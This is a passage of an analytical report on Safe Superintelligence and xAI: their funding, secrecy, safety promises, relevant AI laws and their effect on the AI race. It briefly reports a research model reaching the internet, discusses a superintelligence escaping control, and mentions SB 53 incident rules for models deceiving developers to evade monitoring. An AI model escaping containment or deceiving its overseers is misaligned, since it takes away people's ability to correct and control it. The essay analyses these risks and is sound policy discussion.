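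Better generalisation would probably help with the first half, but it is less clear that it would help with the second. A system that could interpret people well would be less likely to misread an instruction or apply a rule where it makes no sense. But an AI can have an accurate model of what people value and still pursue something else, which was also a weakness in Musk's plan. If training accidentally gave a system the wrong aim, better generalisation could make it pursue that aim more competently and in more situations.

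Sutskever's best evidence that the second half can be solved is human nature. Almost everyone cares about their standing with other people, including people with serious mental and emotional difficulties. Evolution built in that desire quickly and reliably, even though no sense organ detects social standing and the brain has to work it out from many clues. But he has no satisfying explanation of how evolution did it, and nobody knows how to copy it. He considered whether genes point to a particular location in the brain, but rejected the idea because children who lose half their brain still develop the usual regions in the other half.

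This hope is also in tension with the founding statement. If one discovery about generalisation would produce both capability and safety, they would arrive together. Safety would be ahead only if SSI could study the discovery in a weak system for long enough before building a strong one, but SSI has also promised to go as fast as possible.

### The case for the straight shot

Sutskever's main argument is that selling products forces a company into a "rat race" with painful trade-offs. The earlier labs' experience supports him. OpenAI's superalignment team lost resources as ChatGPT succeeded, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because its competitors would not stop. xAI offered one-click photo editing to every user of X after a public warning about fake nudes. A lab that sells nothing avoids these decisions and has no customers to hurt with its mistakes.

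He also argues that a lab without products can do more research with the same money. Larger companies use much of their compute to answer customers' questions, and many of their researchers work on product features. The amount they have left for research is closer to SSI's budget than the headline figures suggest. Proving a new idea also may not take much compute. AlexNet ran on two graphics chips, and no experiment in the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64.

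Patel was sceptical. Public estimates put OpenAI's spending on experiments at $5 billion to $6 billion a year, more than SSI had raised in total at the time. Researchers recognised the transformer's importance only because they kept testing it at larger scales, and a lab with fifty promising ideas has to find out which of them will keep working as they are scaled up. Sutskever's own history is awkward for his argument, since he was asking OpenAI's founders for 5,000 chips in the summer of the transformer paper. He can fairly reply that he needed those to compete with Google, whereas SSI at first only has to convince itself that it is right. But SSI will eventually need to compete on scale to build superintelligence, and the pressure to raise money may well return then.

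### The case against it

Patel's strongest objection was that engineers rarely make things safe just by thinking about them. Flying is far safer than it was decades ago, and serious bugs in the Linux operating system are harder to find, mostly because people used both, noticed failures and fixed them. He saw no reason why superintelligence should be different. Many of its dangers will also depend on how people use it, which a lab can hardly discover alone.

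The comparison with aviation works only for failures that people can learn from. After an air crash, investigators can study the wreckage and the industry can fix the next aircraft. If a superintelligence escaped control, there might be no chance to correct the mistake. That is a reason to learn as much as possible from weaker systems first, and a straight shot gives up most of those lessons. SSI can learn something from its competitors' failures, but fewer of those lessons will apply if its technical approach is as different as Sutskever says.

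Secrecy adds to the problem because outsiders cannot test an AI that stays inside SSI. Outsiders discovered that Grok was consulting Musk's opinions and counted the sexual images it made because they could use it or see what it produced. SSI's staff might be very good, but they would be checking their own work, with their careers and shares depending on the result.

An unreleased system can still do harm. By one account, a research model inside OpenAI reached the internet before the company's September pause. SSI would have to contain increasingly powerful systems for years with a small staff, and then go from a private laboratory to public release in one very large step.

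### Sutskever's change of mind

When Patel asked whether SSI still planned a straight shot, Sutskever answered, "Maybe." He still saw a lot of merit in it but gave two reasons SSI might change course. Superintelligence might take too long to build, and he saw great value in having the most powerful AI "out there impacting the world" because people can't grasp what it is like from an essay. He said even most people who work on AI can't imagine what is coming.

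He said that over the past year he had come to put more weight on AI being "deployed incrementally and in advance", and that this might affect SSI's plans. He predicted that once AI began to feel powerful, companies would become much more "paranoid" about safety, rivals would start to cooperate, and governments and the public would want to act. The pauses and delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 fit the prediction about companies quite well. They also suggest that SSI's competitors were already providing the demonstration he had in mind.

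Patel released the interview on November 25, 2025, though FutureSearch dates it to July 2026. In it, Sutskever gives SSI's total funding as $3 billion, which would have been far too low after Nvidia invested $5 billion in July 2026. The later date makes it look as though he softened the plan when a large new investor arrived, but he had done so about eight months before.

How much Sutskever gave up depends on what he means by gradual release. He told Patel that even a straight shot would involve releasing the superintelligence in stages, and that the only question was "what is the first thing that you get out of the door". SSI could release it in stages and still keep its original promise. This would partly answer Patel's objection, since early users could find faults before everyone had access, but those users would still be dealing with something entirely new. Releasing weaker systems for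 years beforehand would answer the objection much better, but it would also bring the customers, rivals and deadlines that SSI was founded to avoid.

Sutskever committed only to the first kind and left the second open. SSI has not announced a new plan, and in August 2026 its investor Sequoia Capital still described it as a straight-shot lab with one product. Patel also asked more than once what SSI would do differently from other companies to make superintelligence go well. Sutskever said the main difference was its technical approach, which he would not describe, and that he expected all the companies to end up with much the same alignment strategy.

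## What has Safe Superintelligence done since, and what can outsiders check?

Investors have put about $8 billion into Safe Superintelligence in three rounds.

| Date | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion |
| July 2026 | $5 billion, according to press reports | Not disclosed |

SSI's valuation rose more than sixfold in seven months while it had no revenue. In February 2025, Fortune (2025), citing Bloomberg, reported that SSI was seeking more than $1 billion, including half a billion from the San Francisco firm Greenoaks Capital Partners. It raised about $2 billion. SSI had roughly 20 employees at the time, according to JNS, so the investors valued it at about $1.6 billion per employee. James Cham, a venture capitalist whose firm had not invested, called investing in SSI "super-high risk" but saw a chance to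 be part of something that changed the world.

Published totals for Safe Superintelligence's funding conflict. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, gives $8 billion, citing The Economist, which matches the sum of the three rounds. Globes gives $7 billion, and SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) gives more than $7 billion. The lower figures may leave out the first round, since the other two add up to $7 billion. All these totals depend on the size of Nvidia's investment, which neither company has disclosed. Seetharaman (2026), in *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says*, attributes the $5 billion figure to one person briefed on the deal, though Bloomberg had already reported the same amount.

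### Google, Meta and Nvidia

Sutskever once feared Google's lead in the race to AGI, but SSI has since used Google's chips and taken money from its parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet and Nvidia both invested in SSI in April 2025, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*. That same week, Alphabet announced that it would supply SSI with TPUs, Google's own AI chips. SSI relied mainly on TPUs until the summer of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

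Meta then tried to buy SSI. SSI refused, but Meta hired Daniel Gross, its chief executive and co-founder. Ashcroft reports in *Ilya Sutskever snubbed Meta takeover and takes helm at Safe Superintelligence* that Sutskever took over as SSI's chief executive and vowed to keep the company independent. Daniel Levy became president.

One of the three people who had promised to work on safe superintelligence "and nothing else" left after a year for Meta, which sells advertising and is also pursuing superintelligence. His departure is weak evidence of trouble with SSI's research or its safety, because Meta was recruiting from every leading lab that summer. But it left Sutskever in charge of both the science and the company, and SSI has not said who, if anyone, could overrule him. SSI had just over 50 employees by August 2026, according to Globes.

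SSI and Nvidia announced their partnership on July 27, 2026. SSI gets access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of AI computers, and the two companies will collaborate on Nvidia's present and future hardware. SSI said on X that the investment would let it "10x our compute in the next 12 months" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Two people told Seetharaman that the deal came together within weeks.

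Nobody outside SSI can tell how much computing power that means, because the company has never disclosed how much it started with. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, expects SSI to have 0.29 gigawatts in 2028, about a sixth of what xAI had at the end of September 2026.

### Research "worth scaling"

SSI explained the expansion in one sentence: "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling." Sutskever added that it was "time to scale that SSI". According to The Decoder, he has said only that the research concerns "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions". That description fits his interest in why people learn from so few examples.

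July 2026 was the first time outsiders might have checked the founders' central promise that safety would always stay ahead of capabilities. To keep that promise, SSI should have had some evidence that its safeguards were ready for ten times the compute. Nvidia's (2026) announcement describes the goal as "powerful and robustly aligned artificial intelligence" but mentions no safety test, outside review or condition that would stop the expansion. SSI may have done this work privately, but it announced the expansion without publishing its reasons for thinking it was safe.

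Nvidia says it invested in SSI after getting "rare access" to its research. The investment is better evidence that SSI has promising research than a press release would be, since Nvidia has many experts and was about to spend a great deal of money. It is poor evidence about safety, because Nvidia was presumably judging whether the research would work and whether SSI would be a good customer.

### The model that did not appear

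A week or so after the Nvidia deal, Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides Management has invested in SSI, said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that SSI planned to release its first model in August, but SSI itself said nothing. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology publication, describes how the rumour then grew. On August 25 Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, posted that he had just received access to a new model and that it would be the most important release of the year. He did not name the developer, but readers guessed it was SSI because his firm had invested in the company. Later that day Andrew Curran, who writes about AI news, passed on an unverified rumour that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, one of Sutskever's known interests.

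Only Baker had named SSI, so these reports confirmed one another less than they seemed to. Casado might have been testing another company's model, and Curran said he was repeating hearsay. August ended without a launch, so Baker may have been wrong, or SSI may have changed its plans.

SSI had still released nothing by November 14, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026). It had not added to its updates page since the Nvidia announcement. FutureSearch put the chance of any release or public demonstration before 2027 at 5 percent, down from 38 percent in August. It thought a paper at NeurIPS, a large AI conference held in December, was one of the few likely routes. In a longer-term forecast, FutureSearch gives a 42 percent chance that SSI will show the public nothing through 2028.

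### What there is to inspect

An outsider who wants to check SSI's promises has very little to work with.

| What an outsider might look for | What SSI has published |
|---|---|
| Research papers | None |
| Models, products or demonstrations | None |
| Safety framework | None, only the promise that safety will stay "ahead" |
| Safety test results | None |
| Governance documents | No charter, list of directors or investor agreements |
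| Financial accounts | None |
| Statements | A short mission statement, a few updates and the Nvidia announcement |

Some gaps are unsurprising, because a lab with no released model has nothing to put in a model card, and private American companies rarely publish accounts. SSI was founded after xAI and other companies pledged in Seoul to write safety frameworks, so it was not an original signatory. Its charter may be easier to get, because American states normally let anyone order a copy of a company's founding documents. The charter would show whether SSI is a public benefit corporation and might show which shareholders elect the directors, but the investors' side agreements would still be private.

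xAI's record is worse than SSI's in most respects, but far more of it is visible. Outsiders know that xAI broke its own limit on dishonesty because it published both the limit and the score. SSI has set no limit in public, so it cannot embarrass itself in the same way. A clean record means little when there is hardly any record.

### Secrecy and its price

SSI is unusually secretive about its work. According to JNS, job candidates in early 2025 had to put their phones in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, before entering its offices. The company also discouraged employees from mentioning it on LinkedIn.

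There is a reasonable security argument for this. If Sutskever has found a much better way for machines to learn, that idea is probably SSI's most valuable asset. Stealing a finished model requires copying an enormous file, but an employee could reveal the idea in a conversation. A larger lab could then use it at once, with far more computers and perhaps less care. Sutskever already held much the same view at OpenAI in 2016.

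An ordinary start-up would also keep its work secret to protect its lead, so outsiders can't judge from SSI's secrecy how much it cares about safety.

The security argument also covers only part of what SSI withholds. Describing how SSI learns from data could help a competitor, but SSI could name its directors without that risk. It would also reveal little by saying what evidence it requires before a large training run, who can stop one, and what it would do if a model tried to escape. SSI could let outsiders examine the secret parts in confidence, as it did for Nvidia, which also supplies SSI's competitors. OpenAI has let METR and Redwood Research review its internal systems. SSI has not announced giving any safety group similar access.

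### Laws for a lab that releases nothing

Most AI rules apply when a company releases a model. Three laws matter most for a lab like SSI: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the European Union's AI Act. The two American laws set the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, or basic calculations, used to train a model.

| Law | Training compute | Yearly revenue | Does it bind SSI now? |
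|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, basic duties | More than 10²⁶ operations | No minimum | Unknown |
| SB 53, full duties | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million | No |
| RAISE Act, full duties | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million | No |
| EU AI Act, strictest duties for general-purpose models | More than 10²⁵ operations | No minimum | No, unless it puts a model on the EU market |

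California's SB 53 is the most relevant law because SSI has an office in Palo Alto. A company becomes a "frontier developer" under the law when it starts training a general-purpose model and intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations to train it. Later fine-tuning of that model counts toward the total, but experiments on other models do not.

Nobody outside SSI knows whether it has started such a run, but it could have afforded one. Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip, performs very roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second in a large run. Reaching 10²⁶ would therefore take around 70 million chip-hours, or about 290 days on 10,000 chips and two months on 50,000. At a rental price of $2 to $3 an hour, that is $140 million to $210 million, a small part of the $3 billion SSI had raised before Nvidia's latest investment. Sutskever has argued that testing new ideas takes much less compute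 than this, so SSI may not have needed such a run yet, though it probably soon will with ten times the compute.

If SSI does pass the threshold, it will have to report certain serious incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, even if it never releases the model. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. SSI must also not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from its models. A claim that safety is "ahead" might fall under that rule, but is so vague that it would be hard to prove false. The law also protects employees who report grave dangers, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, and it probably does little for staff in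 Tel Aviv.

SB 53's stricter duties apply only to companies that took in more than $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The last duty is the one best suited to a lab that releases nothing, but SSI is exempt because it has no sales, and money from investors isn't revenue. Nvidia's revenue would count only if Nvidia controlled SSI, and a $5 billion investment in a company worth at least $32 billion would buy less than a sixth of it. The law's fines also apply only to the larger companies, so SSI could have a duty to report an incident but face no fine under SB 53 for failing to do so.

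The RAISE Act closely follows California's law but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. SSI's offices are in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, so the act may not apply to it until New Yorkers can use its models.

The European threshold is ten times lower, and the law presumes that a general-purpose model above it poses "systemic risk". The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, even if the company earns little. But these duties apply to companies that put models on the EU market, and the law exempts research and testing before that point. A company that plans to sell in Europe may have to notify the European Commission during training, once it knows a model will pass the threshold. SSI has not announced plans to sell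 there.

The August rumour, from some experts who spoke to Globes, was that people close to Sutskever were already testing a model. Under SB 53, a developer that gives outsiders a frontier model to use has deployed it and must publish a transparency report, unless the access is mainly for evaluation. If investors did have early access, SSI could probably have described it as evaluation.

These thresholds also work less well for SSI than for its competitors. Lawmakers used compute as a rough measure of danger because, with current methods, more powerful models generally need more of it. Sutskever is looking for a method that learns much more efficiently. If he succeeds, a dangerous model could be trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and the law would not apply to its developer.

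### How patient is the money?

SSI's investors have been patient so far. Those who bought shares at the $5 billion valuation could probably have made a large profit if Sutskever had agreed to sell to Meta. Either they supported his refusal or they could not force a sale. Both possibilities are encouraging for SSI's independence, though investors who expect superintelligence to be worth trillions also had a financial reason to wait.

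Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which let them get their money back before the founders if someone buys the company. They often appoint directors and can veto some major decisions, such as a sale, but they normally cannot order a company to release a product. SSI has not disclosed its terms, so outsiders don't know whether its investors have these rights or whether Sutskever controls most of the votes.

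Time is a bigger problem, because a typical venture fund aims to return money to its backers within about ten years. Some of those who invested in 2024 will therefore want a way to sell by the mid-2030s. Sutskever gave Patel an estimate of 2030 to 2045 for the kind of AI he has in mind. If it arrives near the end of that range, investors may need a sale, a share offering or a product long before there is a safe superintelligence.

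SSI can afford research for years. Even if its 50 employees cost $2 million each, the payroll would be only $100 million a year. Competing on scale would take much more money. At the rate SpaceX was investing in its AI business in the third quarter of 2026, $8 billion would last about six weeks. SSI will therefore probably have to go back to investors if its research works, and they will want to see progress before paying for a bigger computer. Investors can also create expectations, as Baker did by telling a podcast audience when to expect a model that SSI had never announced.

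Nvidia may be more willing than most investors to wait for a product. Globes expects Nvidia to recoup its investment through SSI's purchases of processors, so Nvidia can benefit even if SSI never sells anything. But because Nvidia benefits when SSI buys more processors, it has little financial reason to want SSI to pause while safety work catches up.

OpenAI capped its first investors' returns, but SSI has announced no such cap. If SSI builds a superintelligence, its shareholders could make unprecedented gains from releasing it, just when Sutskever might need to tell them to wait.

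## Have the two labs sped up the race or made it safer?

Even a lab that keeps its promises can make AI more dangerous if its existence makes other companies hurry. The fair way to judge xAI and Safe Superintelligence is by their counterfactual effect, which is the difference between this world and one in which nobody had founded them. Nobody can observe that other world, so every estimate depends on guesses about what the same people and money would have done instead.

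A new lab speeds up AI most directly by spending money and using computers that nobody would otherwise have devoted to AI. It can also find an idea that the whole industry copies, as happened with Google's transformer. Its releases may push rivals to release sooner and test less. When a new lab raises a lot of money, other researchers learn that they could do the same.

A lab can also help by publishing safety research or setting an example that other companies follow. Its founder can argue for regulation with the authority of someone who would have to obey it. The lab may also hire people who would otherwise have worked elsewhere, though this helps only if it is more careful than the companies they would have joined.

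### A rough calculation

Suppose a new lab spends $10 billion a year and the other frontier labs together spend $100 billion. Let r be the fraction of the new lab's resources that would have gone to those other labs anyway. Only the remaining fraction, 1 − r, is added effort. If r is 0.9, the new lab adds $1 billion.

To turn this into time, assume for simplicity that AI progress is proportional to total spending.

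| r | Added effort | Increase in total spending | How much sooner a year's progress arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $1 billion | 0.9% | 3 days |
| 0.5 | $5 billion | 4.8% | 17 days |
| 0.2 | $8 billion | 7.8% | 27 days |
| 0 | $10 billion | 10% | 33 days |

The effect is eight times as large when r is 0.2 as when it is 0.9, so people who agree about everything a lab has done can still disagree about whether it mattered. The figures in days are probably too high, because researchers at different labs often duplicate each other's work. If progress grew with the square root of spending, the effects would be about half as large.

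The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, has modelled Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median estimate that the decision postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates this effect. In the table, a new lab with an r of 0.9 would cancel those two to three days within a year. The two estimates come from different models, so only their rough size is comparable.

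Rules that slow everyone would do more. Lifland estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before any company could use a new frontier model for AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two months.

The simple calculation also assumes that a dollar buys as much progress at the new lab as it would have elsewhere, but researchers who leave a large company lose its computers, code and colleagues. If a new lab gets 40 cents' worth of progress out of each dollar, and half of its money would otherwise have gone to its rivals, it slows the frontier down. However, rivals may spend more in response. A 2 percent increase would add $2 billion, twice the lab's direct effect at an r of 0.9. When r is high, these indirect effects matter more than the lab's own budget.

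### What xAI added

xAI's r differs a lot between people, chips and money. Its founding team came largely from DeepMind, OpenAI and Google, and most of them would presumably have gone on building AI there or at a similar company. Some of its investors, such as Nvidia, Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz, also back other AI companies, so part of their money would probably have reached a competitor.

Some people who bought SpaceX shares for the rockets and satellites would not have bought shares in an AI company instead, and Starlink's profits would not have gone to OpenAI. xAI's r has therefore probably fallen since the merger, which means each dollar it spends now adds more to the race than a dollar did in 2024.

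Chips were scarce for much of this time, so xAI's purchases often made rivals wait for theirs. But xAI also put up buildings and power supplies unusually fast, and some of that capacity would not exist yet without xAI. SpaceX now rents about 325,000 of the chips to Anthropic, so xAI may be speeding up frontier AI development more by providing Anthropic with chips than by developing Grok.

### Grok's place in the race

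A lab puts the most pressure on its rivals when it is level with them or ahead. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis combines tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into a single index, on which xAI's Grok has risen and fallen several times. In July 2025 Grok 4 ranked first, slightly ahead of models from Google and OpenAI, Scientific American reported. xAI then fell behind, but in August 2026 Grok 4.6 scored 61, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind two Anthropic models, which scored 63 and 62 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

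In October, Artificial Analysis replaced the index with a harder version that gives 60 percent of its weight to tests with private questions or answers. On October 27, it announced that Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 50. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI* lists Grok 4.7 at 35 on a slightly revised version of that index. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, got 36.

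Grok 4.6 fell from 61 on the old index to 31 on the new one because the tests changed. Grok's fall in the ranking is harder to explain, because Anthropic and OpenAI released much stronger models that autumn and private tests are also harder for developers to prepare for. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

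xAI's results have fallen short of Musk's forecasts. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reports that he expected Grok 4.7 to "exceed all current models". According to IBTimes UK, he said in November that the unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, which he called a masterpiece, and predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months. xAI's computing power makes that possible, but Anthropic will presumably keep improving its models too.

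### Did rivals react?

In July 2026 four developers released frontier models within eight days, beginning with Grok 4.5. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) notes that six labs then had a model scoring above 50 on the old index, up from two in early June. The date of GPT-5.6's public release is poor evidence that OpenAI was responding to Musk, even though releases this close together look like a race. According to the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI had first given the model only to selected partners because the American government wanted time to assess it, so the public release date depended at least partly on officials.

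OpenAI plainly reacted to Google in December 2025, when Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT after Google released Gemini 3. Its clearest reaction to xAI was defensive. In August 2026 OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, the programming tool that SpaceX had bought, because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. The worry was reasonable, because Musk had admitted that xAI partly distilled OpenAI's models. The companies made a new agreement that December, with stronger protections for OpenAI's models and their output, according to bdnews24's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The dispute shows that OpenAI takes xAI seriously as a competitor, but it does not show that Grok made OpenAI work faster or test less.

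A careless lab can also lead rivals to weaken their safety rules, even without overtaking them. OpenAI said in its 2025 safety framework that it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. xAI's late test results and missing limits could provide an excuse to do so, especially if Grok became a leading model again. But a company could also point to several other competitors, so xAI's share of the blame would be hard to determine.

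### What xAI gave back

xAI has contributed little safety research that other labs can use. Most of what it publishes is about tests of its own models, often with tests that other people designed. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI developed MASK, for example. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, became an adviser to xAI when it launched in 2023, which may help explain why the company adopted the test.

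xAI has also released the weights of older models, Grok-1 in 2024 and Grok 2.5 in 2025. Outside researchers can study an open model in ways that the developer of a closed one would not allow, but anyone can also strip out its safeguards. Neither model was close to the frontier by then, so both the benefit and the danger were probably modest.

Musk's political advocacy is a better argument for xAI. In August 2024 he wrote that California should probably pass SB 1047, though he called it "a tough call". The bill would have required companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have applied to xAI, so Musk risked more by supporting it than he had by signing the pause letter.

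In September 2026, Musk also supported Amodei's proposal to slow frontier AI development, as did Altman and Hassabis, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei wanted independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination among labs in democratic countries, and eventually an arrangement that included China. Altman followed Anthropic in promising to let evaluators in, but Alberto reports only general support from Musk.

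Musk may not have needed xAI for any of this. He was calling for AI regulation years before he founded it and would probably have backed SB 1047 without a lab of his own. Owning one made his support more credible, because he was offering to bear some of the burden. But xAI's dealings with regulators have been less helpful. In 2025 it signed only the safety chapter of the European code of practice, objecting that other parts would harm innovation, and it is suing to block Minnesota's law on AI tools.

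On balance, xAI has probably sped up the race somewhat. It brought in a lot of new money and built data centres that the leading labs now use, while its benefits to safety are mainly political support that Musk could have given without founding xAI.

### SSI and the neolabs

SSI has released no model, so no competitor has had to rush out a better one. It has also published no safety research. Any effect it has had on the race so far has come from hiring people and raising money.

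SSI's r is probably high. Its investors Alphabet, Nvidia, Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz all invest in other AI companies too. Gross left SSI for Meta, which is fairly direct evidence that at least one of the founders could have worked there instead. If r is 0.8, SSI's $8 billion added $1.6 billion of effort, spread over several years. SpaceX spent about ten times that on its AI business in a single quarter. SSI may even have slowed frontier progress a little by employing Sutskever on work that no other lab can use.

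That would change if SSI's research succeeded. A method that let machines learn from far fewer examples would be valuable to every lab, and SSI could not keep it secret forever. Competitors could hire SSI's staff or work out the general idea once they saw what its model could do.

SSI may have had a larger effect as an example to investors. It is the best-known of the neolabs, heavily funded AI research start-ups that often have no product. Radical Ventures' *the rise of the neolab* says that funding for model developers outside the frontier labs stayed below $1 billion a quarter through early 2024 and then "inflected at SSI". Radical counts more than 40 neolabs and $40 billion over three years. It invests in neolabs, so it has an interest in making the boom sound historic, but other counts also show a boom. Singh reports that The Economist found 29 neolabs founded over two years, with $23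 billion between them. Fewer than 35 percent had released anything commercial.

Investors now fund AI companies at a very early stage. Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* describes Ben Spector, a 25-year-old doctoral student at Stanford who had no product idea and no near-term plan to make money. His lab, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion. By September 2026, at least nine AI companies had reached a billion-dollar valuation that year within six months of their founding, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu. Huxiu lists an xAI co-founder among the people behind them.

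SSI did not start the investment in new labs. Radical itself describes OpenAI and Anthropic as the "existence proofs" that investors cite when they back a new lab, and xAI had raised $6 billion a month before Sutskever announced SSI. But SSI showed that a famous researcher's company could reach a $32 billion valuation without a product or even a public plan for one. If The Economist's total includes SSI's $8 billion, the other neolabs raised $15 billion. If SSI's example attracted a tenth of that, it brought in $1.5 billion, about as much as the $1.6 billion that SSI added directly. Some of this money would have gone to frontier labs anyway, so the same discount applies.

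Some of the people who work at neolabs are also new to the race. Radical finds that more than 40 neolab founders came from DeepMind, more than from the other three frontier labs combined. But Mint reports that the labs are also drawing promising students away from universities, where many might have published their work or spent years on something else. For these recruits, r is low. Because many neolabs look for alternatives to current methods, including AI that improves itself, one success could matter more than one would expect from the average lab's budget.

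### A company and a charity

Thinking Machines Lab shows what SSI might have looked like with a product. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded it in February 2025 and brought with her about 20 former OpenAI employees, according to Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent*. The company raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation. In October 2025 it launched Tinker, a service that lets researchers and developers adapt AI models to their own purposes, and in July 2026 it released the weights of a model called Inkling.

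Outsiders can therefore test the company's work and build on it, which they cannot do with SSI's. Tinker also lets people without a large data centre do serious research, some of it presumably on safety. But people can use the same kind of tool to train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Selling a product did not keep the team together. By January 2026 one co-founder had gone back to Meta, and another had left for OpenAI along with the chief technology officer. Their moves are further evidence that r is high for people at this level, since the leading labs wanted to hire them all along.

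Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, took a different route with LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in Montreal in June 2025 with about $30 million in donations. He wants to build a system he calls Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without having goals of its own. It would estimate the probability that another AI's planned action would cause harm, and the operator could block the action if the risk was too high.

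Musk and Bengio both put truth at the centre of their plans. Musk expects a superintelligence that loves truth to protect people because it will find them interesting. Bengio avoids relying on this by proposing a truthful adviser with no wishes at all. It is uncertain whether anyone can train such a system, and a user could probably turn a very good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and then doing it.

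A nonprofit also has no shareholders who gain from an early release. Its weakness is a lack of money, which led OpenAI's founders to move away from the same structure. LawZero's budget of $30 million is what SpaceX's AI business spent on capital about every four hours in the third quarter. LawZero can do research with that money and may produce something that larger labs adopt, but it cannot train a frontier model.

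### The case for another lab

Founders of such labs usually say that superintelligence is coming whether or not they take part. In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei argues that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, and that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Musk gave a similar reason in 2023, saying that a pause did not seem realistic. The American lead is short enough to make this a serious argument. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, in an extract reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

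Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require international coordination. He proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume research only if China insisted on racing, and then as slowly as the American lead allowed. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes his colleagues' plan to delay superintelligence until 2040.

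Even if somebody will eventually build superintelligence, the date isn't fixed, and a few extra years could matter a great deal to people trying to make it safe. The "coming anyway" argument therefore supports founding a lab only if the lab's improvements to the outcome outweigh the harm of bringing the date forward.

The other main defence is that more labs prevent a monopoly. Musk wanted xAI to be a third option besides Google and OpenAI. OpenAI, itself now an incumbent, agrees that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power" and says it wants many companies to succeed. This argument was strong in 2015, when Google had few serious rivals, but each new lab reduces the danger of a monopoly by less than the one before. The argument is weaker for xAI, founded in 2023, and weaker still for Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, because by then OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and several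 Chinese companies were already competing.

Competition also does not guarantee that power stays dispersed. If one lab got far enough ahead by using AI to improve AI, the number of companies trailing it might not matter. A lab can also prevent someone else's monopoly while concentrating power in its own founder. Musk, for example, holds 82 percent of SpaceX's votes.

### The case against it

Critics say each new entrant makes it harder for the labs to slow down together. Singh reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, argued that competition between developers could make safety harder to prioritise and called for more coordination between companies and governments. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that slowing down will require cooperation between companies and ultimately between governments.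 He warns that it will be too late to arrange this if nobody prepares in advance.

Suppose each frontier lab has a 90 percent chance of joining a voluntary slowdown and decides independently. The chance that all of them join is 81 percent with two labs and 53 percent with six, the number that Artificial Analysis counted in July 2026.

The labs would not really decide independently. If the leaders agreed, public pressure on the others would grow, and a law could bind them all without their consent. Musk's support for Amodei's proposal shows that an extra competitor need not be an obstacle. According to Alberto, the main refusals came from governments. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook".

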